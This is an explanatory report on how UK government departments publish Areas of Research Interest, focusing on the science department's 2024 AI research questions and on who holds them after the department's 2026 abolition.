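# The Government Office for Science, Areas of Research Interest and the UK government's questions about AI

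## What are Areas of Research Interest, and what does the Government Office for Science do?

Areas of Research Interest (ARIs) are topics and questions on which a UK public body wants more evidence. The term also refers to the document that lists them. Government departments have published these documents since 2017, usually as a set of themes with questions under each and an email address for researchers who can help. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides science advice to ministers, writes the guidance on compiling them, but each department decides what to include in its own.

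The Government Office for Science's web page *Areas of research interest*, which gathers the documents, lists five aims for ARIs. Departments should use them to bring academic evidence into policy decisions, reach a wide range of suppliers, engage with researchers, get stronger evidence at better value for money, and share research commissions. The Universities Policy Engagement Network (UPEN, 2024) points out that departments can also use the lists to share research with one another.

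ARIs are not a form of procurement, and their questions come with no funding. Researchers who want to work on a question generally have to apply to a research funder or find support inside their own university. *A review of 'Areas of Research Interest' (ARIs)* (Smithson, Mycock and Buckley, 2026) reports that the Food Standards Agency, which in 2017 was one of the first bodies to publish ARIs, has said explicitly that its ARIs are not an invitation to tender. The Government Office for Science's guidance for officials, *Writing and using Areas of Research Interest* (2022), suggests that a department facing many requests for money should make clear that its document is not a list of funded projects.

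ARIs also do not cover everything government wants to know, or limit what researchers may study. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato (2022), in *Areas of research interest*, found that some departments leave out topics that are politically or operationally sensitive, while others publish only the topics on which they currently want outside help. A question's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that officials have no interest in it. All three have worked in GO-Science, Cuccato as leader of the team that developed the guidance, and Oliver and Boaz as academic fellows. They note that researchers often dismiss ARIs as badly written research questions, and they prefer to call them "research needs", meaning topics on which to start a conversation.

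### The Nurse review and the first lists

In December 2014 the government announced an independent review of the research councils, the public bodies that award grants to researchers. Sir Paul Nurse, director of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, wrote the review. *Nurse review of research councils* (2015) made recommendations that went well beyond the councils' management, because Nurse saw a fault in how government dealt with research as a whole. Oliver and Boaz, in *Areas of research interest offer a window into government*, summarise his argument that government was not getting value for money from its spending on research, that the gap between funders and policymakers was too wide, and that departments were not getting the evidence they needed.

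The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Bringing science to the heart of government* (2016) summarises a debate in January 2016 at which Nurse explained the remedy. Nurse proposed a single body to bring the seven councils together and give them a stronger voice in government. Nurse also wanted better links between policymakers and researchers across Whitehall, among ministers as well as officials, and proposed a committee of ministers under a senior chair. Nurse held that subject experts should take the decisions on research, and that departments could make their needs known without choosing which projects won grants.

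The first proposal led to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), now the main public funder of research. According to the National Audit Office's *Cross-government funding of research and development* (2017), the government introduced the bill that created UKRI in response to the review. ARIs grew out of a more modest recommendation, that departments maintain "statements of need" setting out their most important research questions. Nurse also called for an overall statement of research needs across all departments. Each department instead produced its own document, which is closer to a statement of need than to the overall statement. In 2026 the Institute for Government still warned, in *Government and academia*, that a process led by departments can reproduce the divisions between them. It gave one counter-example, a list on clean energy for which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero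 consulted ten departments.

Some departments had already told researchers what they wanted to know. The environment department, Defra, had an evidence plan in 2006. In 2017, government began to expect every department to do this publicly. By February 2018 the series had reached its eleventh document, from the Department for Work and Pensions. In *Areas of Research Interest*, Whitty (2018), then interim Government Chief Scientific Adviser, explained that officials constantly meet practical questions that research could settle, and that if they never pass those questions on, nobody should be surprised when researchers fail to address them. One of Whitty's three examples was how robotics and new autonomous systems might improve public services, so questions close to AI were there almost from the start.

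### GO-Science's role

The Government Office for Science says it is operationally independent and works across all of government. For administrative purposes it is part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which took over science policy in 2026 when the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who in August 2026 was Professor Dame Angela McLean, leads the office. Areas of Research Interest (ARIs) are a small part of its work. It also convenes the scientific group that advises ministers in an emergency, and coordinates the network of departmental Chief Scientific Advisers (CSAs).

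A CSA is the senior scientist in a department. The job varies between departments, but the National Audit Office found that it may include advising ministers, challenging the evidence behind decisions and overseeing scientific committees. It also noted that GO-Science has no direct role in directing research, a limit that still matters for ARIs. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato add that the office relies on "soft power", meaning networking and influence.

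Departments write, own and publish their ARIs, and their officials deal with the researchers who respond. GO-Science manages the guidance, as Narayan (2026) confirmed in March in the parliamentary answer *Government Departments*. It advises any department that asks, at any stage of drafting, and runs a network of the officials who work on ARIs. It also maintains the collection page, which includes an archive for departments that have since been restructured, and sponsors a searchable database of ARI questions.

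The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) does not publish Areas of Research Interest (ARIs) of its own. Narayan (2026), then a junior minister at DSIT, said this in the parliamentary answer *Science*, in reply to a March 2026 question about updating GO-Science's ARIs. The office gives advice and input, and each department is responsible for developing and updating its own document.

Publishing ARIs is now government policy, and Smithson and colleagues describe it as a requirement on the relevant ministerial departments. Yet the office in charge of that policy works by persuasion. It can improve a draft that a department brings to it and remind a department that its list is out of date, but the department decides whether to start work on a new one.

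### From first draft to publication

GO-Science published one version of its guidance on 28 January 2022 and updated it on 8 November 2024. The 2022 version contains an eight-step sequence:

1. The CSA's office drafts new research interests from the department's objectives.
2. It consults government scientists and analysts on the relevance and context of each one.
3. It consults policy and delivery teams, who can tell whether a question bears on the policy issues in front of them.
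4. It consults academics on the framing. They can put a question in terms that other researchers will recognise, and they can point out where evidence already exists.
5. The CSA gives final sign-off.
6. The department publishes the document and sends it to outside experts and the academic community.
7. The department organises activities to gather evidence, such as workshops.
8. The department assesses which gaps in the evidence have now closed, and for which ARIs.

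Academic advice at the fourth step can change what the department does at the seventh. If good research already exists, a synthesis of it and a roundtable may serve the department better than a new study.

Ministers must also clear an ARI document before it is published, at a stage that falls between the fifth and sixth of the eight steps but is not listed among them. After the CSA signs off the document, it goes through the department's own clearance process. Officials book a slot on the "grid", the government's timetable of announcements, only after ministers have cleared the document. The department then sends it to GO-Science for the collection page. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato describe much the same order in practice, and add that the relevant directors approve the text before the minister does.

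GO-Science presents the sequence as a guide, and departments adapt it. In most of the departments that Oliver and colleagues observed, drafting was mainly internal. The chief scientific adviser (CSA) asked the science and analysis team for a set of questions, and some departments then tested the draft on their science advisory council. Defra consulted much more widely, holding a two-day conference in 2018 with people from industry, research and practice. More recently, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport refreshed its list in May 2026. Crick (2026), who had overall responsibility as the department's CSA, credits the detailed work in *From research questions to evidence infrastructure* to the CSA team, who consulted policy and analytical colleagues and refined the questions. Two academics on policy fellowships, from University College London and the University of Manchester, contributed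 from inside the department.

### What each question should carry

Under the 2022 guidance, an ARI can be broad or narrow and need not be a question, but it should concern an evidence gap that matters to the department's priorities and that its in-house specialists cannot fill. The Department for Transport found it useful to keep a longer list of every topic on which it lacks evidence, and to choose from it those most relevant to the year's priorities.

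GO-Science also wants each ARI to include information that helps outsiders judge whether and how to respond. The department should give each ARI a priority level, based on the priority of the objective behind it and approved by the CSA. It should state whether the need is short-, medium- or long-term, and define those terms in the introduction. It should also name its proposed action, such as a discussion with academics, a new commission, or an offer to collaborate on a bid to another funder. According to the guidance, it is helpful to include any link to a current policy debate or to work elsewhere in government, where the department can.

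The proposed action is the most useful of the four in practice. A researcher with a finished study and a researcher with an idea for a grant application need different things from a department, and neither can tell from the question alone whether to get in touch. At the next refresh, officials can also check whether they took the action, such as holding a planned roundtable, although they may struggle to prove that research changed a policy. Oliver and colleagues found that by 2022 most documents included contact details, along with "asks" and "offers" for each ARI.

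### How often departments update, and how current the lists are

In 2019 GO-Science and the Treasury completed the Science Capability Review, a study of how well government used science. Its second recommendation was that all departments publish ARIs and update them every year, which was the first interval government set. CSAs, analysts and the heads of the policy profession in each department were to develop the ARIs together.

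Departments did not keep to the yearly schedule. In its January 2022 guidance, GO-Science conceded that publishing a new document every year might not be feasible for many departments, and allowed slightly longer gaps. It advised departments to begin reviewing a list a year after publishing it. It expected most updates to be quick, with heavier revision when objectives changed, usually after a spending review (the exercise in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets). Oliver and colleagues counted at least ten departments and other bodies that had updated their lists in the two years to summer 2022. The UK Government's *Realising our ambition through science* (2023), a progress report on the 2019 review, nevertheless lists the recommendation as completed. Its supporting text shows that departments had published ARIs, but not that they had updated them annually. GO-Science both oversaw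 the work and carried out this evaluation.

According to the Institute for Government, the recommended interval since the November 2024 update has been around three years, or less if an organisation's structure or priorities undergo major change, but there is no fixed time requirement. This is close to what departments were already doing, since Smithson and colleagues put the usual cycle at two to three years.

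Whitehall departments took longer to publish their Areas of Research Interest than some accounts suggest. Oliver, Boaz and Cuccato wrote that every department had published at least once by summer 2022, but Oliver and Boaz, writing four years after they began working with GO-Science in 2019, said the Treasury still had not. The March 2023 progress report limited its claim to departments "that would benefit" from engagement with academia and industry, all of which it said had published. By 2026 the Institute for Government stated, without that qualification, that all Whitehall departments had published.

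Smithson and colleagues record the spread of ARIs beyond Whitehall departments to the UK Parliament in 2020, the Welsh Senedd and Leeds City Council in 2022, the Scottish Government in 2024 and the Welsh Government in late 2025. A parliamentary committee typically opens its ARIs for a few months to find evidence for scrutinising existing policy, whereas a department uses them to look years ahead to policy it has yet to make. Smithson and colleagues find no standard template across these bodies. The Institute for Government, which looked only at Whitehall, finds that recent documents are becoming more alike, along the lines GO-Science recommends.

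The lists vary a good deal more in how current they are. The Institute for Government found that more than half of departments have updated theirs since the general election of July 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office is among the latest, having published its list on 11 May 2026 (FCDO, 2026). A sizeable minority still have lists from before the change of government. The Home Office's main list dates from June 2019, which makes it more than twice as old as the guidance recommends and means it predates the release of ChatGPT by over three years, although the department did help to produce separate ARIs on economic crime in 2025. As a lighter alternative to a full rewrite, the Institute for Government suggests that each year a department could work with its policy teams to pick a few core questions from its existing list and ask researchers to concentrate on those.

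The most important date for the government's questions about AI is 26 February 2024, when the science department last updated its list (DSIT, 2024). On a three-year cycle, a new version would be due in early 2027, but the department's abolition in July 2026 was the kind of structural change that calls for an earlier one.

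## What did the science department ask researchers about AI?

The science department, DSIT, published its first ARI document, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Areas of Research Interest* (2024), on 26 February, a year after the government created the department. The document covers the directorates in alphabetical order, which is why AI comes first, and briefly describes each team's work before listing its questions. According to the publication page, each policy team drafted its own section, so the AI questions came from the officials who worked on AI.

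The questions are probably a few months older than the document. Its privacy notice is dated 24 November 2023, and the online safety team still wrote of taking forward the Online Safety Bill, which had become law that October. The AI part therefore shows what officials wanted to know in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. DSIT framed most of its research interests around what it had to deliver in the next two to five years, which means between 2026 and 2029. The earliest answers were due in 2026, the year the government abolished the department.

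DSIT does not appear to have replaced the list. In January 2026 the publication page still showed no updates since the day of publication. The Institute for Government's mid-2026 review gave several examples of newer lists, none of them DSIT's. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported the decision to close the department on 22 July. There is less evidence for the six months before that, but none of it suggests a second version.

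### The six groups of AI questions

The AI part has 41 entries in six groups, and some entries contain two or three questions.

| Group | Entries | Examples, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 7 | What puts an occupation at greater risk of replacement? What would quickly show AI's effect on jobs? |
| Productivity and growth | 4 | How far does AI affect the productivity of individual firms? What sort of AI businesses should the UK try to attract? |
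| Other effects on the economy and society | 8 | What are the barriers to adopting AI? How will AI affect trust in institutions? |
| UK capabilities | 6 | What unmet need for computing power does the UK's AI sector have? How much AI talent enters and leaves the country? |
| Public sector productivity | 5 | Will investment in AI reduce public sector costs in the long run? What does the public sector need in order to adopt AI? |
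| Assessing and preparing for risks | 11 | Which risk assessment methods suit AI best? Which risks are the most urgent to mitigate? |

The labour market group of questions gives researchers the most guidance, because it is the only one in which DSIT suggested a method. Officials wanted the UK labour market broken down into tasks, by sector and region. Researchers could then model several levels of AI capability and estimate how many jobs each level would put at risk.

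Some of the other questions assume the desired result. DSIT asked how to ensure that public attitudes to AI are positive, which leaves little room for finding that people have good reasons for their doubts. It also asked how to ensure that AI increases public sector productivity, although its next question, whether AI will reduce costs in the long run, can be answered no. A few questions outside the risk group also concern safety. DSIT asked how to make sure that the public sector adopts AI safely, how far the risks of highly capable systems were holding back adoption across the economy, and whether progress in AI safety could remove that obstacle.

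The risk group is the largest of the six, with eleven questions. Computer Weekly's *Government sets out research plans for 2024* covered the questions on jobs, inequality, productivity and competition but mentioned none of those on risk.

### The eleven questions about risk

One of the eleven questions is how to ensure that AI is used ethically, and another is how to reduce bias when using it. These two are the vaguest of the set, and neither specifies a setting, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, in which a researcher could measure bias and test a remedy.

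DSIT asked which forms of risk assessment suit AI best. This is hard to answer because risk registers usually score each risk by its likelihood and impact, and analysts estimate likelihood partly from past events, which are scarce for a newly released system. DSIT also wanted possible scenarios for various AI risks one, three, five, ten and more years ahead. The longest of these go well beyond the horizon DSIT gave for most of its list, and the one-year scenarios would need redoing every year.

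DSIT also asked whether companies have enough incentive to invest in measuring, preventing and mitigating risk. In standard economic reasoning, a company tends to spend too little on safety if other people bear the losses from its failures, so the answer depends partly on whether injured people can make the company pay. That depends in turn on how to establish AI's part in a particular harm, which DSIT asked in its question about causation.

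Three questions deal with resilience and crisis planning. Officials asked which "human systems" can withstand the effects of AI and which are more fragile. They asked how to apply defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead straight to disaster. They also asked how best to keep stress-testing the UK's playbooks, its plans for responding when a risk becomes a crisis. The wording implies that some form of these playbooks already existed, but DSIT did not describe them, so outsiders who have not seen them can test them only in general terms.

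The remaining two questions are which data or indicators would reveal a major change in risk and which risks most urgently need mitigation. DSIT gave none of its 41 AI entries a priority level or a proposed action, and only the scenario question has its own timescale.

### The risk function, the register and the AI Safety Institute

Several of the risk questions look like problems that come up in compiling a risk register, and DSIT was compiling one at the time. It described a national AI risk register covering the whole economy, a single reference on AI risks that regulators, departments and outside groups could use to decide where to act next. DSIT had also drawn up a "responsibility register" and secured agreement across Whitehall on which department holds which risk.

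DSIT said it was researching specific risks and ways to mitigate them through two bodies, the Central AI Risk Function and the new AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute dates from November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its job was to examine and test new frontier systems, the most advanced AI models of the day, and to do fundamental research on how to keep people safe as AI progresses. DSIT did not explain how the two bodies divided the work. It also took on coordinating departments so that they put the mitigations into practice.

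An answer to the question about method would help officials score the entries in such a register, and an answer about indicators would help them decide when to revise a score. But the ARI document does not include the register or even list its risks, so it does not show readers the assessment that DSIT wanted help with.

### Attributing a harm to AI

DSIT asked how to separate AI's contribution to a harm from that of other causes. Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool and misses a cancer. An investigator has to work out what the doctor would probably have concluded without the tool. That requires records of the tool's inputs and outputs, and some knowledge of how often doctors miss the same cancer unaided. A useful answer would explain how to compare outcomes with and without AI, specify the records needed, and give a rule for cases in which AI was one of several causes.

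The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, has since worked on that rule, and issued its final statement on liability for AI harms in 2026. The usual test in English law is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach of duty. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that AI's autonomy and opacity can make it hard to understand exactly why a system produced a particular outcome. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the taskforce nevertheless concluded that these difficulties are no more severe than those in other fields, and that the common law can accommodate them.

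For some cases with several wrongdoers, the taskforce pointed to the principle of "material contribution to damage". Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* retells the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with only human employees and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. If a court cannot treat either discharge as the cause under the strict test, it may be enough that each one materially contributed to the damage on the balance of probabilities.

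This helps a judge more than it would have helped DSIT. A court has to settle only one dispute, and can do so with incomplete evidence. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* notes that if a system has not logged key inputs, judges can adopt the practical approaches they use in other technically complex cases. But officials who want to know how much of a rise in online fraud comes from AI need a statistical estimate across thousands of cases, and they may not be able to say that AI caused any particular one. Economists and epidemiologists are better placed than lawyers to produce that estimate, provided someone has recorded the use of AI.

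Engineers who investigate accidents would have to supply much of the rest. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, safety and legal researchers at the University of York, argue that regulation increasingly requires safety engineers to provide evidence of responsible AI use, but that their discipline lacks the concepts and methods to do so. They distinguish between moral, causal, role and legal responsibility. That distinction would have improved DSIT's question, which is about causes but could easily draw answers about blame.

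The wording is open to all these disciplines, and DSIT clearly wanted a method. But it treats "AI" as a single thing that either did or did not play a part, when the choices of a developer, an employer and a user may all have contributed. It also leaves out the purpose, although compensating a victim, counting incidents and deciding whether to regulate require different standards of proof. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives one reason the purpose matters. It warns that legal uncertainty about AI can make suitable insurance hard to obtain, and that people harmed by an uninsured system may get no help or need it at public expense.

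### Finding early indicators of risk

In its question about monitoring, DSIT asked for data sources or indicators that might reveal major changes in its risk assessment, and for signs of risks that nobody had yet identified.

For a known risk, an answer would name something measurable that changes before the harm occurs. If the worry is that AI will help criminals write convincing scam messages, the results of regular tests of how persuasively models can write would change sooner than the number of victims, which rises only after the harm has happened. The researcher would then have to establish the measure's normal range and how far it must move before officials act. They would also have to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm, since a team that has responded to several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Computer scientists can supply the tests, and statisticians and epidemiologists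 have long experience of detecting real changes in noisy data.

Researchers cannot choose an indicator for a risk that nobody has thought of. A broad system for collecting incident reports might work instead, with people reading the reports to look for patterns that fit no existing category. This is closer to accident investigation and intelligence analysis, so a research team that is good at one half of DSIT's question may have little to offer on the other.

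DSIT asked for data sources, so a researcher who already holds a relevant dataset can answer the question. The reference to "the risk assessment" is less helpful because DSIT did not say which risks it had assessed or how it had rated them. DSIT was clearer about what to measure when it asked for rapid indicators of AI's impact on the labour market. It also said it already had evidence on every topic in the document but did not say what that evidence was, so a researcher proposing an indicator could not tell whether officials were already tracking it.

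DSIT planned to load its research interests into the ARI database as single lines, which would remove the little context they had. Researchers who wanted more could volunteer for events, briefings or joint research through DSIT's online survey, and the Chief Scientific Adviser's team was willing to discuss a study's design at an early stage.

### What the AI questions leave out

Nothing in the AI part concerns alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. The rest of the document contains many more questions about AI, but none about alignment.

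The largest set comes from the online harms team, which had ten entries on generative AI, almost as many as the AI team had on risk. They cover deepfakes, public trust in information, and whether generated content might evolve to avoid detection faster than detection tools improve. The same team asked whether AI would worsen the spread of disinformation. The cyber security team asked whether AI models need their own security principles, and whether installing a model gives attackers new ways into the surrounding system. It also asked how AI would change the demand for cyber security skills, but not how attackers might use AI.

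Other teams mostly saw AI as a tool or a market. The data policy team asked whether data centres could cope with demand from AI, and telecoms officials asked whether AI could help manage the radio spectrum. The Geospatial Commission, which dealt with location data, was interested in using AI to map underground pipes and cables. The Office for Life Sciences was interested in the potential market for AI services.

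The absence of alignment from the document does not show that DSIT thought it unimportant. The department warned that the document did not cover all its research, and it had just set up an institute to do fundamental work on AI safety. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported that by 2025 the institute was putting more emphasis on alignment and control in its research agenda. Officials may have left the technical questions to the institute, but if so, they did not tell readers. A machine learning researcher who wanted to work on alignment would have found no question in the document to cite in a grant application.

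The AI questions also leave gaps closer to the department's own policy work. DSIT said it wanted to understand how well AI safety mitigations work, but it asked no question that would compare them. It listed effective regulation among the five areas of its AI strategy and was developing a framework to evaluate its regulatory interventions, but the AI part has no question on how to regulate AI. The team responsible for "pro-innovation regulation" had its own long list of questions, including how to anticipate when a new technology will need rules and whether regulation by sector can keep up with changing markets, which could apply to AI but never mention it.

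## What do other departments ask about AI, and who is responsible for DSIT's questions now?

Most other departments ask about AI in their own field. A researcher who studies AI in schools or benefit offices will often find a closer match in the ARIs of the departments responsible for them than in DSIT's 2024 list.

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS, 2026) updated its list in May and made AI and digital technologies one of ten themes that run across its work. It wants to know how AI "reshapes production, distribution, valuation, and trust" in its sectors. Its examples include the algorithms that distribute content and ways to trace the origin of synthetic media. The creative industries team asks narrower questions, such as how AI is likely to affect business models, intellectual property and skills, and how it will change film and high-end television. The culture team is interested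 in using AI against art crime, including to identify and recover stolen works. Crick, the department's Chief Scientific Adviser, says AI is also changing gambling products, sport analytics and the interpretation of heritage.

The Department for Education (2025) lists its AI questions under the heading of technology. It asks how AI can reduce workload and improve teaching, how schools can adopt it without widening inequalities, and how easy access to generative AI has already affected schools and colleges. It also asks what security risks AI brings to education and children's social care, and what forms of regulation and enforcement might protect children's interests and data. DSIT led on the technology, but its AI questions left out regulation. The Department for Education also names the role of technology in child development and wellbeing as one of five areas where it particularly welcomes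 research.

AI comes up in nine of the 109 questions that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) published in June. Two concern the labour market, including how AI will affect different groups of workers. Six concern the department's own services, which support more than 23 million people. Officials want to use AI to reduce fraud and error, and to group claimants so that they can design services for each group. They also want to understand the environmental effects of their growing use of AI.

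Like DSIT, DWP sometimes builds the desired answer into the question. It asks how to remove the barriers that stop customers and staff from trusting its use of AI, which assumes that the systems deserve trust. DWP also says that its legal duties mean it needs reliable data for automation, and asks how to achieve that reliability "or effectively work around it". A researcher might reasonably reply that a department deciding people's benefits should not work around the need for reliable data.

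The last of DWP's nine questions is how to adapt research methods to measure the impact of such fast-moving technology. The education department had asked a nearly identical question a year earlier. By the time a long trial reports, schools or jobcentres may no longer use the version of the product it tested, and a method that solved this for one department would probably help the other. Neither department mentions the overlap in its list, although DWP directs researchers to the ARI database to find interests that departments share.

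The two economic departments ask less about AI. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026), which became BIST in July, mentions AI in four of the 101 questions on its list, updated in March. It asks which AI-based services for businesses are emerging abroad that the UK could develop, and what ethical and regulatory problems employers face when using AI in the workplace. It also asks how automation and AI affect trade and employment, and how businesses see the department's own use of AI to analyse their data.

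The Treasury (2024) has two questions that name AI. One covers AI's potential productivity benefits and how to increase its uptake. The other covers AI's possible roles in developing, delivering and evaluating public policy. In January 2026 an MP asked when the Treasury would publish a newer list. In his reply, the minister Dan Tomlinson described the existing questions as "long-term and enduring" (Parallel Parliament, *Treasury*, 2026).

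### Risks from the most advanced systems

None of these five departments appears to ask about the risks specific to the most advanced AI systems, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or that acts outside its operators' control. The education department's security question is about schools and care settings. The Treasury asks what risks new technologies pose to the financial sector, and how to understand the economic effects of the threats in the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. Either of the Treasury's questions could cover advanced AI, but neither mentions it.

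This is a natural result of letting each department write its own list. DWP has no reason to ask whether a model could help with a cyber attack if another department is responsible for finding out. But it meant that when the government abolished DSIT, its eleven questions about assessing and preparing for AI risks had no real counterpart in the other departments' lists.

### How the government divided DSIT's work

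Andy Burnham announced the abolition of DSIT on 22 July 2026, in one of his first decisions as prime minister. The government argued in the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy and belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI) went to the Cabinet Office. Science went to BIST, and telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department, renamed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

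A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. It houses AISI and a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. Vallance was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023 and led GO-Science when it published its 2022 guidance on ARIs.

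The taskforce's stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. The government cited the Vaccines Taskforce from the Covid-19 pandemic as a model because it was an empowered unit, clearly accountable to the prime minister. The stated remit does not include assessing or reducing the risks of AI. Putting AISI in the same office may help its findings reach the people who write the strategy, but the government did not explain in its announcement how the two will work together.

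The change had critics from the start. The Institute for Government had called the creation of DSIT an "all-too-rare example" of a well-thought-out reorganisation because it brought related policy areas together. An article in Civil Service World, *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), warned that putting AI policy in a different department from digital and data policy could make good decisions harder.

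The Government Digital Service has now moved again, having left the Cabinet Office for DSIT only in 2024. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the 2024 move had caused operational delays. Its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, cited that finding in a statement covered in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state on 3 August, in a letter the committee published the next day as *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026). According to Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), she asked whether a list published in the media of where DSIT's teams would go was accurate, when the moves would finish, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. She saw merit in spreading these policy areas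 across government, but feared "fragmented policy delivery and vital issues slipping down the agenda". At that point, BIST would not confirm who the new science minister was, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

Onwurah had asked for a reply by 21 August. The same three ministers signed a fuller breakdown, which became public three weeks after that date. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that BIST received AI growth, investment and infrastructure, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics. The culture department received cyber security, digital skills and oversight of the tech sector. Narayan serves in both the prime minister's office and BIST, the two main holders of AI policy.

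The ministers also admitted that they had yet to allocate a "small number of policy areas", and some staff still did not know where they would work. It is unclear whether those areas include the Central AI Risk Function, the DSIT team that researched AI risks alongside AISI. The July fact sheet mentions neither that team nor the national AI risk register. The GOV.UK page for the closed department now describes its responsibilities as split between BIST, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, but gives no further information about the areas still unallocated in September.

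### Who is responsible for each group of questions

The government has assigned policy subjects to departments but has not assigned DSIT's research questions. The table matches those questions to government bodies by subject. "Stated" means that a government document or the ministers' letter gives the body that subject, and "inferred" means that the body is the most likely to be responsible, given its other work.

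| DSIT's group of AI questions | Stated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | AI Economics Institute, for research on jobs and wages | DWP, for policy on employment |
| Productivity and growth | BIST, for AI growth and investment; AI Economics Institute, for research on productivity | None |
| Other effects on the economy and society | AI Economics Institute, for research on adoption and market structure; culture department, for digital skills | Culture department, for trust in institutions |
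| UK capabilities | BIST, for AI infrastructure and investment | BIST, for research strengths and AI talent |
| Public sector productivity | AI Taskforce, for AI adoption | None |
| Assessing and preparing for risks | AISI, for testing and research on advanced systems | AI Taskforce or Cabinet Office, for the risk register, crisis plans and company incentives |

The public sector questions have the clearest new owner. Ownership of the risk questions is the least certain, because AISI studies the technology and several of DSIT's questions were not about the technology. For example, whether companies have enough incentive to invest in safety is a question for economists and lawyers, and stress-testing the UK's crisis plans is work for emergency planners. The centre of government could take on both, but no published document names an owner for either.

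The economic questions are better covered. The Treasury and DSIT set up the AI Economics Institute as a joint research organisation, and the prime minister's office has taken over DSIT's share. The institute's prospectus contains twelve priority questions, which cover most of what DSIT asked about jobs and productivity and are often more precise. For example, DSIT asked only how far AI affects firms' productivity, while the institute also asks through which channels it does so, what determines whether a firm realises the gains, and who receives them.

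The institute has also moved on from the task-by-task modelling that DSIT suggested. It considers such estimates useful for showing where AI may have effects, but notes that they measure what AI could do, not how deeply firms have built it into their work. It plans to seek data on actual use, including from AI companies, and to build dashboards that detect changes quickly. This would partly meet DSIT's request for rapid indicators.

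The institute intends to work with GO-Science, AISI and the Bank of England on scenarios. It wants to study economic risks, such as the UK's dependence on other countries for computing power and energy. It does not set policy, so its answers will affect policy only if a department acts on them.

### What has happened to the 2024 list

There is no sign that any successor has adopted or replaced DSIT's ARIs. The government did not mention them in its fact sheet or its announcement of the taskforce. GO-Science keeps an archive of lists from restructured departments, and DSIT's document now qualifies for it. Archiving would keep the text public but would not make anyone responsible for replying to researchers.

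The successors' own lists do not fill the gap. Both are from 2026 but predate the reorganisation, the culture department's by two months and BIST's by four. The culture department's section on "Creative Industries and Artificial Intelligence" therefore covers AI only as it affects the creative industries. BIST is now responsible for AI infrastructure, but its list has no question about computing power.

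The Cabinet Office is the furthest behind. Its list appears to date from 2019 and sets out priorities for that year under headings that include public services, the civil service and digital innovation (Cabinet Office, 2019). Any questions about AI in it were written more than four years before AISI existed. Government Skills, the body responsible for civil service training, asks more recently in *Priority Research Topics and Questions* what helps senior leaders to manage a transition to AI and how to forecast the AI skills that officials will need. Those questions are about AI adoption in government, not risk.

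A full rewrite could take many months. DWP plans to add new questions to its published document and the ARI database as they arise, instead of waiting for the next complete version. The Cabinet Office could publish the eleven risk questions in the same way, after removing any that AISI has since answered.

### AISI's research agenda and grants

AISI tells researchers what it needs through its own research agenda, published in May 2025, and can pay for some of the work. The agenda groups topics mainly by type of risk, including cyber attacks, the misuse of biology and chemistry, criminal uses of AI, systems that act with little human supervision, and AI's influence on what people believe and do. It also covers possible remedies, such as alignment.

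AISI has issued grant calls on some of these topics. In October 2024 it opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants programme, with £4 million for the first round and up to £200,000 per project. "Systemic" refers to the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects, such as healthcare or energy networks, so the programme was close to DSIT's question about which human systems can withstand the effects of AI. In July 2025 AISI announced the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project, as well as access to computing power.

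A grant call is far more specific than an ARI. Applicants know how much money is available, when the call closes and how AISI will judge their proposals. DSIT's questions came with none of this, but the list stayed open after any single call would have closed, and DSIT also invited responses from people who already had evidence and did not need a grant.

Much of AISI's agenda is for researchers who can test or build AI systems, while DSIT addressed its questions to every discipline. A machine learning researcher who found nothing on alignment in the ARI document could apply to the Alignment Project. Economists may soon have a similar route, since the AI Economics Institute plans to commission outside research in its priority areas.

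A department can also find money for its ARIs after it publishes them. In 2025, the Home Office and the National Economic Crime Centre (NECC) published a joint list on economic crime, which GRIP's *UK agencies highlight interconnections of economic crimes* describes as a call for research on offences such as fraud, money laundering and corruption. NECC wrote in its 2025–26 annual report that a first research project had since been funded by the Asset Recovery Incentivisation Scheme, which returns part of the money seized from criminals to the agencies that recover it. DSIT's risk questions have no comparable source of funding outside AISI's programmes. There is also no longer an obvious official to whom a lawyer could send a method for establishing AI's part in a harm, or a political scientist could send research on how companies respond to safety rules.

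## Do the published questions reach researchers and change policy?

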